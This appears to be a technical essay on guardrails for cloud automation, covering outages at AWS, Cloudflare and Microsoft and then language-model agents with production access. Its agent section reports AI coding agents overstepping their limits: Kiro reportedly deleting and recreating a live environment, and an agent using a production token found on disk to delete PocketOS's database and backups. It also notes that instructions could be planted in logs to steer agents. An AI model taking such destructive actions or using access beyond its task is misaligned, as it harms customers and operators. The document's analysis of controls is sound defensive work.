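AWS identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after they disappeared. Some customers waited another 15 minutes because their systems had stored the empty lookup result.

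AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, since the same fault could have occurred in any region. The existing addresses kept working, although AWS couldn't add capacity in the usual way. By October 28 AWS had installed a corrected version everywhere. Switching off automation is a good fallback when the system can safely stay in its current state for a few days. A cooling plant can't keep the same settings that long, because the weather and the heat from the servers keep changing.

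### Overload that sustains itself

The wider outage continued for almost 12 hours after the addresses came back. AWS spent most of that time recovering EC2, its service for renting virtual machines.

EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

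This doesn't end by itself. Suppose, for example, that 20,000 servers need leases, the software can process 1,000 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after 5 minutes. The software handles attempts in order and can't recognise expired ones.

In the first 5 minutes, 5,000 servers get their leases. The other 15,000 attempts then expire, and those servers try again. The software spends the next 15 minutes processing the expired attempts, and by the time it reaches the second round, those have expired too. New attempts now arrive at 3,000 a minute, three times as fast as the software can process them. The software stays fully busy but grants no more leases, even though the original fault is gone.

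Doubling the capacity to 2,000 a minute wouldn't stop the queue from growing. Emptying the queue and then admitting only 1,000 attempts a minute would give the remaining servers their leases in 15 minutes. AWS's engineers had no prepared procedure, but they eventually did something similar. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the management machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

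The delayed work then overloaded the next system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines. That system caught up at 10:36 a.m., and AWS removed its last limits on requests at 1:50 p.m.

In February 2026, a recurring Microsoft security job was supposed to block anonymous access to certain storage accounts, but faulty data made it also block accounts that Azure's virtual machines needed. Microsoft had released the job region by region, yet the effects of the faulty data quickly reached every region, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). After engineers stopped the job and restored access, the waiting requests overwhelmed an identity service in one region, and automatic retries overwhelmed it in another.

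Microsoft's engineers added capacity twice, but the new machines were soon overloaded too. Almost four hours after the overload began, they started to remove all traffic from the service. They let it back in gradually and finished about two hours later. This order probably delayed recovery. When retries cause the overload, cutting the load should come before adding machines.

An automatic limit would be faster still, but it has to measure the right quantity. In December 2025 a configuration change made each request to another Microsoft service require more processing. The service limited the number of requests, which stayed normal while the processors became overloaded, so the limit never took effect. AWS plans to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue in one of its EC2 systems. That seems better, because a queue grows whether too many requests arrive or each one takes too long.

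In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein (2026) expects overload to keep contributing to outages indefinitely. Operators can still prepare for it by rehearsing a restart with a full queue. AWS said it would add tests of lease recovery for this reason.

### Speed limits on removing capacity

The delay in network settings caused a second guardrail to do harm. AWS's Network Load Balancer checks the health of its machines and stops sending traffic to any that fail. On the morning of October 20, it brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the check, passed the next one and failed again, so the load balancer kept removing and restoring them.

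The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Customers saw connection errors wherever the remaining machines couldn't handle the load. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but the errors continued until engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36.

AWS responded by adding what it calls a velocity control, which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The largest share that the load balancer can remove without overloading the rest is

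1 − load / total capacity

If 100 equal servers are running at 60% capacity, the load balancer can remove 40 of them without overloading the rest, but at 90% it can remove only 10. Operators therefore have to set the removal limit for the busiest hour or have the software recalculate it as the load changes.

Such a limit can help even when the health checks are right. Suppose 50 of the 100 servers are broken and the load is 60% of total capacity. Removing all 50 gives the others 120% of what they can handle, and they may fail too. With a limit of 20 removals, 80 servers share the traffic. The 30 broken ones lose 37.5% of the requests, but the 50 healthy ones run at 75% of capacity and keep working.

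At 40% load, the same limit would be harmful, because the 50 healthy servers could handle all the traffic and keeping 30 broken ones in service would needlessly lose requests.

Automatic server replacement needs a similar check. During the outage, Amazon's Redshift data service tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. EC2 couldn't supply new machines, so the replacement jobs got stuck and made the affected databases unavailable. AWS didn't finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. the next day. If the software had first checked whether it could get a new machine, it could have left the old one in place and alerted an engineer.

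### Two changes that reached Cloudflare's whole network

Cloudflare releases new software versions in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and rolls them back automatically if an alarm fires. Until recently, however, a system called Quicksilver sent configuration changes to 90% of servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Two such changes caused global outages within three weeks of each other.

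The first outage began on November 18, 2025, when a change to database permissions filled a Cloudflare file with duplicate entries (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The file helps an AI model distinguish bots from people, and Cloudflare generated a new version every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The program that reads the file reserves memory for 200 entries. When the file exceeded that number, the program crashed and customers' websites showed errors.

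The limit of 200 was a reasonable guardrail against excessive memory use, but the program had no safe response when a file exceeded it, such as rejecting the file and continuing with the previous one.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this didn't contain the damage, because the file went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. A query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one otherwise, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time.

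For customers on an older version of the program, every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. These customers saw no errors, so an alarm that counted only errors would have missed the problem.

An automated test detected the Cloudflare outage after three minutes, but engineers took almost three hours to stop the bad files. They then inserted an old file by hand, and most traffic recovered six minutes later. Soon afterwards, a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard.

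The second outage, on December 5, began while engineers were gradually releasing an urgent security fix. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the fix, so they turned off the tool's rules with a killswitch, which disables a misbehaving rule on every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before. Using it triggered an old bug, and 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves began to fail.

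Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) supports killswitches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. Cloudflare had successfully used the killswitch involved in the outage during earlier incidents, so removing it would be a mistake. Cloudflare would do better to test it on every type of rule and send its instructions to a few servers first.

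In the December outage, Cloudflare lost 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to losing all of it for 7 minutes. If the instruction had gone to 1% of servers first, the alarm had again taken three minutes, and an automatic rollback had taken one more, the loss would have been equivalent to less than one second of all traffic. The alarm would probably have been just as fast, since more than a quarter of the requests on those servers would have failed.

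### Staged configuration and the last working data

Cloudflare began a repair programme called Code Orange: Fail Small, which took priority over all its other work. Its main aim was to release configuration the same way as software. The team responsible for each service chooses the release stages and the measurements that trigger a rollback.

A long bake time is impractical for a file that Cloudflare replaces every five minutes to keep up with attackers, because a one-hour wait would hold up about 12 newer files. But both 2025 faults caused visible errors almost immediately, so running each change on a small share of servers for even a minute or two would probably have caught them. Cloudflare considers near-instant global changes useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

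The programme also made software that receives bad data keep its last working configuration where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, each service either lets traffic through with reduced protection ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"). For the bot file, an old version is clearly better than an outage, because the model would only be slightly worse at recognising new bots.

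Old data can also be dangerous. The AWS outage began when an Enactor restored an old plan. Similarly, an access list may still include someone dismissed that morning. Such data need a maximum age, after which the program blocks access or calls a person.

Failing stale also depends on recognising that the new data are bad. A program can easily detect a file it can't read, but detecting a readable file with wrong contents is much harder. In October 2025, AWS's customer support site could bypass an account system that failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

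Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete on May 1, 2026. Cloudflare (2026) reports the following results:

- Products that process customer traffic now receive configuration in stages, with automatic rollback. A new tool called Snapstone packages the changes, so each team no longer has to build its own system.
- Critical products use the last working configuration where they can. Engineers reviewed the other failures case by case.
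- Engineers have backup access to 18 key services. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security tools had kept some of them from the systems they needed to repair. More than 200 people practised using the backup access on April 7.
- Some services, such as the one that runs customers' programs, have separate copies for different groups of customers. Free customers receive changes first. Cloudflare was still extending this to other systems.

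Cloudflare says this work would have prevented the two global outages, which is plausible because both faults would have shown up on the first few servers. But the claim is about known faults, and one of the programme's changes had already caused another outage.

### The clean-up task that withdrew 1,100 address blocks

Some companies own blocks of internet addresses and let Cloudflare handle the traffic to them. Cloudflare announces these blocks, called prefixes, to other networks. If it withdraws an announcement, traffic can no longer reach the customer.

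Cloudflare staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered this risky and automated it as part of Code Orange. The new task regularly asked a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion and then deleted them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task named the "pending delete" filter but gave it no value. The database software treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

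The Cloudflare task started at 17:56 UTC. Engineers responded at 18:13, after one of the company's own websites failed, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. In those 50 minutes, it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, or about 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in about 3 hours and 16 minutes.

Even if nobody had known about the bug, a limit of 50 withdrawals would have stopped the task after 2 minutes and 16 seconds, almost 15 minutes before anyone at Cloudflare responded. About 1,050 prefixes would have stayed online.

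The limit has to cap the total number of prefixes withdrawn over a long enough period. A limit of 30 a minute would never have stopped this task. A limit of 50 an hour would have, but if the task could resume automatically each hour, it could still withdraw 1,200 prefixes in a day, so a person should have to restart a task after the limit stops it. The right limit depends on how many prefixes customers normally remove. A large customer leaving Cloudflare might need to exceed it, and an engineer could approve that case.

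Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker of this kind. A dry run could have prevented the outage, since a list of all 4,306 prefixes marked for deletion would have looked wrong immediately. Cloudflare had tested the removal process as a customer would use it, but not the task running on its own, and its test data weren't realistic enough to reveal the fault.

Stopping the task prevented further deletions but didn't restore the deleted records. Cloudflare kept customers' chosen settings and the live state of its network in the same database, so each deletion removed both. Reinstalling the old software wouldn't have repaired the database either.

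Many of the prefixes had only lost their announcements, which customers could restore from the dashboard starting at 19:19. Engineers had restored about 800 of the 1,100 prefixes by around 20:30. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that connect a prefix to a Cloudflare product, so engineers had to rebuild those settings and send them to every machine in the network. They finished at 23:03, 5 hours and 7 minutes after the first withdrawal. Cloudflare gives the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes, which doesn't match its timeline.

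Cloudflare plans to fix this by saving snapshots of the live state separately from customers' settings. The network would run from a snapshot, and Cloudflare would release each new one in stages. If the database went wrong, engineers could return one customer or all customers to the last working snapshot, then repair the database while traffic continued. Customers couldn't change their settings during the repair, but that is much less harmful than being offline. Cloudflare didn't say in its May announcement whether the snapshots or the circuit breaker were finished.

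### Time to detect, stop and restore

The next table measures each outage from the start of its effects on customers. For Cloudflare's February outage, "mostly restored" means the 800 prefixes.

| Outage | Detected | Harmful action stopped | Mostly restored | Fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Almost at once | A single deletion, over at once | 2 h 37 min (DynamoDB only) | 14 h 32 min |
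| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 56 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | 3 min | 24 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Microsoft Azure, February 2–3, 2026 | 9 min | 1 h 32 min | 4 h 44 min | 10 h 19 min |
| Cloudflare, February 20, 2026 | 17 min | 50 min | 2 h 34 min | 5 h 7 min |

Detection took up a small part of every outage. In Cloudflare's two 2025 outages, engineers spent most of the time before traffic recovered finding and stopping the bad change. Once they had, a known-good state was available and traffic recovered within minutes. An automatic rollback would have helped most in these two outages.

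In the other three outages, most of the time passed after the harmful action had ended. Cloudflare spent 84% of its February outage restoring what the task had deleted. Rolling back the software faster would have made little difference. Limits on deletion, saved copies of the live state and a rehearsed way to handle the backlog would have saved more time.

Five outages are too few to show how common each pattern is, and they aren't a random sample, because operators publish detailed accounts mainly of their worst failures. AWS lists 18 such summaries since 2011. If a guardrail stops a bad change in the first minute, there is usually no public account.

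### Similar failures later in 2026

On July 23, 2026, Microsoft prepared to isolate some network equipment in its West US region for maintenance. Its software first confirmed that a second path would stay open. Petri's *Microsoft* quotes the company's explanation that a bug then marked more devices for the same maintenance. The automation removed routes the check had not covered, and traffic in and out of the region failed for almost five hours (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft’s Californian outage*).

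This resembles AWS's stale check. Microsoft's check was correct for the original list of devices, but the automation acted on a longer one. Repeating the check on the final list just before removing any routes would have caught the difference.

In October, a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones. The control logic for the backup power was misconfigured and didn't properly check the voltage and a circuit breaker's position, according to Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026). The generators failed to start. The German trade site speicherguide.de, in *Google Cloud* (2026), adds that slow storage recovery and overloaded fallback zones prolonged the disruption. During the recovery, Google Cloud told customers in *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) that existing work had priority and that they might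 not yet be able to start anything new, which is a sensible way to limit the load on a recovering system.

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed for about 24 hours in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage affected 74 countries. Microsoft had released the faulty update in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests had missed the bug because they used only older, weaker machines that were less susceptible to it, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

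The bug appeared when Teams automatically moved its traffic to the main network gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Some servers stopped responding, and Microsoft's software redirected their traffic to the others, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Servers that engineers returned to service failed again when traffic reached them.

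A limit on removing servers would not have been enough here, because the servers really had stopped working. The gateway would also have needed to reject some requests before its servers were full, and Microsoft would have needed to keep the redirected traffic out of other regions. Microsoft had separated its regions' capacity for that purpose, but another fault let the overload through.

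## Language-model agents with access to production, 2025 and 2026

The programs behind those outages had narrow jobs. AWS's Enactor could only install plans in a directory, and Cloudflare's clean-up task could only delete prefixes, so engineers could in principle have listed every action each program might take and set a limit on each. They can't do this for a language-model agent with a command line, because it can run any command its permissions allow, in any order.

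Operators accept agents that choose their own commands because they can't list every possible fault in advance. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes four versions of an agent that maintains Elasticsearch, a widely used search database. The third version could carry out only predefined repairs. The fourth chooses its own commands and can work on the host machines, because fixing one 18-hour outage had required finding another database's leftover data on a host's disk.

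A run of this agent takes about 150 seconds and involves about 30 tool calls, or one every five seconds. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each call, the run would take at least 15 minutes.

One response is to limit the agent to a short list of actions. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), the agents can propose only seven kinds of repair, and a small program validates each proposal before anything runs. If the program rejects a proposal, it reports which rule was broken, and the agent can try again up to three times. The design therefore doesn't depend on trusting the agent. But the agent can't make a repair that isn't on the list, and a permitted restart can still hit the wrong service.

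### The Kiro outage and its two explanations

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's article on the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

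Amazon blames user error, not AI, and says a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing AWS bills, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requires authorisation before every action by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

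If Amazon is right, the missing guardrail was a correctly limited role, which would have made AWS refuse the deletion no matter who requested it. The Financial Times account implies that two other guardrails were missing: a second person's approval and narrower permissions for the agent than for the engineer.

The accounts differ more on blame than on what happened. All three guardrails could have been missing at once. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, closing a gap that the newspaper described but Amazon did not mention in its explanation.

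Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The role's permissions would have allowed that. But engineers whose roles are too broad rarely use the extra permissions, because most know that deleting a live environment is drastic. Their judgement is an informal guardrail, which is lost when an agent inherits the role and works unsupervised.

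Deleting and recreating something can be a normal operation, as in the earlier example of changing a virtual machine's pricing type, but agents have found it difficult. When Yang and colleagues gave that task to four early agents in 2025, three failed while trying to save an image of the existing machine, the step that preserves the old state. The fourth edited one line of a configuration file and left the rest to Terraform, an established tool that handles the replacement itself.

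### Agents that borrow a person's permissions

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with the backups on the same storage volume. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment. The agent reportedly used an access token that was also valid for production.

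Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, explains that the agent found this long-lived token on disk and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. Volumes deleted from Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but the API, which scripts had always used, deleted them immediately. Railway recovered the data and now keeps deleted data for 48 hours however the request is made.

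Railway had built the right guardrail but applied it to only one of two access routes. The risk was tolerable while the unguarded route served mainly scripts that engineers had written for a known purpose, but an agent will use any route that works.

A token valid only for staging would have stopped the deletion earlier, because it couldn't have touched the production database. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Backups also need to be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to access them.

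Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply these ideas at Google, where agents must have identities separate from those of the people who build or use them. An agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and only when the task needs them. Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the agent that made it.

Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't help when a person carries out its bad advice. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon said only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. An early version of an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the phrase was removed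 before the meeting the document was written for. A senior executive wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to the most important deployments. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

Whichever version is right, that engineer was in the same position as someone approving an agent's action. Approval adds little protection if the approver's only information comes from the agent. A dry run or a canary would have tested the advice against the system itself.

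### Google's gateway between the agent and production

Google puts a separate control program between its AI Operator and production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it the Actuation Agent, or Actus, although its job is to apply fixed checks. A repair goes through these steps:

1. AI Operator investigates an alert, selects a repair from the tools that Actus offers it, and submits a request.
2. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into a fixed plan.
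3. It makes a dry run of the plan.
4. It checks that the action concerns an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
5. If the risk score is high or production is in an unusual state, it sends the plan to a person, even if the agent would normally be allowed to act alone.
6. It carries out the plan and keeps polling the infrastructure until the action has succeeded or failed.

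At present AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations.

Draining a cell means sending no more traffic to one group of machines. The risk has to be calculated at the time of the request because it depends on the load. Suppose three equal cells share a service's traffic and each runs at 60% of its capacity. Draining one raises the other two to 90%, which is acceptable. At the evening peak, each cell runs at 70%, and draining one would push the other two to 105%.

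The check for concurrent actions exists for requests that are safe alone but unsafe together. For example, two agents working on different alerts at the quieter time might each ask to drain a different cell. Granting both requests would send the last cell 180% of the load it can handle.

The open-incident check would have helped in the PocketOS case, since a routine staging task is no reason to touch a production database. But it is fairly weak during a real outage, because an agent can cite the open incident for a badly chosen repair.

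Staff can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. This is valuable in a large outage, when many agents may react to the same symptoms. But pausing an action doesn't reverse it, and a half-finished drain may be worse than a finished one or none. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, still had hours of repair work left after they stopped their clean-up task. The button also has to work when the systems around it have failed.

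Google separates reasoning from execution mainly because language models change quickly and don't always give the same answer. If the safety rules were part of the agent's instructions, engineers would have to verify again that each new model follows them. Actus applies the same rules whichever model sends the request, and engineers can test it like ordinary software. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends the same division, in which the agent proposes actions and the surrounding system decides which ones it may take and when. Simplex designs for physical plants separate capability from authority in a similar way.

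The separation also offers some protection against attackers. Someone could plant instructions in a log file, hoping an agent will follow them, but those instructions can't switch off a check that runs in another program. They could still lead the agent to request an action that passes all the checks.

The six steps may also fail to stop an honest mistake, such as the agent misreading the fault and draining a healthy cell while there is plenty of spare capacity. The gateway limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis but doesn't correct the diagnosis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't report how many of its actions were wrong or how many Actus blocked.

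### Microsoft's network agents

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (June 2026), Arun Malik, who works on Azure's networks at Microsoft, described a similar system for repairing routers, switches and other network equipment. The system divides the work among four agents. The first classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. The second writes a plan that includes conditions for success and for giving up. The third locks the affected devices and carries out the plan, and the fourth checks the result.

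Before changing a device, the system runs the blast-radius check described earlier and saves the device's configuration. Each agent can work only on assigned devices, with limits on how often it acts and how many devices it affects at once. After the repair, the fourth agent monitors the device for a set period, which works like the rollback window of a software release. If the device's health gets worse during that period, the system automatically restores the saved configuration.

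After a failed repair, Malik's Microsoft system rolls the change back, whereas Google's AI Operator starts a new investigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether AI Operator first undoes the failed attempt.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. Repairs that used to take hours now take minutes. Fewer than 5% of its interventions were unnecessary, and none of the unnecessary ones affected customers.

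These are good results, but the paper gives no incident counts, so it's hard to tell how strong they are. If 100 unnecessary actions caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 such actions, the upper limit would be about 0.03%. The 90% also excludes unusual incidents, which the first agent passes to people. Those are probably the ones where an agent is most likely to do damage.

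There is little outside evidence. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Undoing a failed repair

The most developed research on rollback for agents is by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*. Their system repairs applications that run on Kubernetes, which manages packaged programs across many machines. Its central rule is that a completed repair may not leave the system worse off than before. To apply the rule, STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are:

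severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely bad. The agent records the severity, runs up to 20 commands and measures again. If the severity is the same or lower, the repair stays. Otherwise a separate program undoes the commands in reverse order. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

| Repair | Severity before | During | After the last command | Outcome |
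|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a service | 15 | 22 | 11 | Kept |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

The rule uses only the state at the end of a repair because many good repairs temporarily make things worse. A rule that stopped the agent at the first increase would have prevented both successful repairs in the table.

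Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never rises above its starting value, because each repair either ends with severity no higher than when it began or is undone, which restores the earlier severity. But customers are also affected during a repair. In the last example, the severity doubled before the undo started, and the proof puts no limit on that increase. The 20-command limit shortens the time customers are exposed to the higher severity, but it doesn't limit how much harm they suffer in that time.

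The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing works perfectly. The first assumption is hard to satisfy in a data center, where engineers and other controllers make changes too. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 5 seconds to 10, and an engineer then raises it to 20 to end an outage. If the agent later undoes its own change, it restores 5 and overwrites the engineer's change. To prevent this, the undo should restore the old value only if the current value is still 10. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) calls such a check a later-writer guard and leaves the operator to provide it.

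For the second assumption, STRATUS blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also rejects commands that wait for user input and commands joined together in one line, since nobody could check all the possible combinations. Without these restrictions, about 10% of the agent's commands would have caused it to hang.

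The severity score doesn't count lost data, so deleting a failing service together with its database might clear every alert and look like a successful repair. The ban on destructive commands is therefore essential to the rule, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of such commands may be incomplete.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt per problem. Rollback made the agent more successful as well as safer, because each new attempt began from the original fault, without the effects of a failed repair. This is a reason for Google's AI Operator to undo a failed repair before it tries another.

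On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved 9 with or without the undo. In eight problems, restarting the affected programs cleared the fault, so there was little to undo. The benefit of rollback therefore depends on the fault, and 13 problems are too few to estimate it precisely. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably get more repairs right the first time and need the undo less often.

With retries, STRATUS took 14 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt. In a real outage, an operator might prefer to call an engineer after the second failure.

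### Trying a repair in a sandbox first

GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, is designed to catch bad repairs before they reach production. A language model proposes several repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic. The system tests each one in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the application that replays the last five minutes of measurements and then simulates the next 60 seconds.

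A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The blast radius is the sum, over the affected services, of each one's traffic weight times the share of the simulated minute it spends degraded. The system then calculates

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

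Suppose a restart degrades one service with weight 0.8 for 15 seconds and another with weight 0.5 for 30 seconds. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the worst candidate has a blast radius of 0.9 and the restart has a reversibility of 0.10, the restart gets a confidence of 0.55. This is below the default threshold of 0.6, so a person has to decide. A traffic shift with the same blast radius and a reversibility of 0.30 gets 0.65 and runs automatically.

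The researchers caused five kinds of fault, 100 times each, in a test application with 30 running components. "Collateral damage" in the next table is the share of previously healthy services that a repair harmed.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% | 0% |
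| Language model limited to five action types | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The list of five action types accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage. The sandbox and the threshold accounted for the rest, but added about 8 seconds per action and a lot of work for people. By contrast, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of network agents, found that a more structured interface made the agents more reliable but didn't change how often they harmed other customers. Those agents tended to give up when they ran into trouble, and the network already isolated customers from each other. A restricted list probably helps most where nothing else isolates one service from another.

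Operators can set GuardedAct's threshold to favor safety or agent independence. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. A threshold of 0.3 gave the best recovery rate and sends so few actions to people that it is almost the same as having no threshold, yet removing the threshold check reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points. The average recovery time of 61 seconds also looks too short if people reviewed a third of the actions. An on-call engineer may need several minutes just to open a laptop, so an operator should expect slower recoveries.

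The sandbox doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right, so if the agent restarts the wrong service and the simulation shows no harm, the restart goes ahead. The sandbox also relies on a complete map of the dependencies between services, and a missing dependency makes an action look safer than it is.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Rollback cannot undo an irreversible action, so the system has to recognise such actions before they run. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. The table adds a data-center example for each.

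| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing | Reading a log |
| Has an exact reverse | Running the reverse action | Changing a configuration value |
| Has only an approximate remedy | Extra work or expense | Deleting a server that engineers can rebuild |
| Has no remedy | Impossible | Destroying the only copy of customers' data |

The paper argues that a better language model can't make an action easier to undo, and that only better tools or a different order of work can. This is true of actions already taken, but a better model may avoid taking irreversible ones, so the choice of model matters more than the paper suggests.

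*Can You Undo It?* bases its approval rule on five classes, R0 to R4. By default, the operator's ordinary rules apply to R0 and R1, and a person has to approve anything from R2 to R4. The class depends on the installation as well as the command. For example, overwriting a file is easy to reverse if the system saved a copy first, but may be permanent otherwise.

The paper also warns against using reversibility as the only test. Shutting down a payment service is easy to reverse, but customers can't pay while it is down. An approval rule therefore needs a limit on harm as well, such as GuardedAct's blast radius.

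Requiring approval only for the dangerous classes keeps the number of requests manageable. If 2 of the Elasticsearch agent's 30 calls needed approval and each took 30 seconds to check, a run would last about a minute longer. The reviewer would also have more reason to read both requests carefully.

The approver needs to see what recovery would involve. *POLAR* (2026) works out the sequence of recovery steps before the action runs and includes it in the request. An approver can judge "Delete this volume; recovery: none" much more easily than the command alone.

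*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that can't change any infrastructure until a person clicks to approve. The median time from detecting a threat to that click was 6.3 seconds. Such speed can be a warning sign, because a few seconds is too little time to think hard about cutting off a server.

Where possible, it's better to make an action reversible than to ask for approval. Railway's 48-hour delay made deletions reversible, and STRATUS did the same by moving files instead of deleting them. The delay has to be longer than people need to notice a loss. They will miss a database the business uses every day within minutes, but nobody may look for a yearly archive until long after the 48 hours are over. The agent also mustn't have permission to empty the backup volume or shorten the delay.

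Some actions have no reversible version. If an agent publishes a password, deleting the post doesn't make the password secret again, and engineers have to replace it everywhere. An operator can require approval for each such action or withhold the permission altogether. Withholding permission to publish seems the better default for an agent that repairs servers, which would hardly ever need it.

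## Testing the controller and its guardrails before release

An operator who has set up approvals, limits and rollbacks still has to check that they work, and watching the controller behave well isn't enough. Suppose a cooling controller makes a decision every five minutes and proposes a forbidden setting once in 10,000 decisions, or about once every 35 days. A month-long trial could end before the guardrail rejects anything.

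Engineers need to test separately whether the controller chooses well and whether the guardrails work when it chooses badly. Realistic problems are enough to test the controller's choices. To test the guardrails, engineers have to cause the problem themselves, preferably by sending a bad command from a script. If they wait for the controller to make a mistake, its own filter may remove the bad command before it reaches the guardrails.

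| Deliberate fault | Correct response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A water temperature setting above the limit | The local control system rejects it | Whether the old setting stays in force |
| A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low | A comparison with a second thermometer raises an alarm | The true temperature when the alarm fires |
| A cut connection between the controller and the plant | The fallback controller takes over | Time to the takeover and the highest temperature |
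| Two requests to drain different groups of servers at once | The gateway refuses the second | The load on the remaining servers |
| A false alarm during a harmless release | The old version returns | Recovery time, and whether the old version can read current data |

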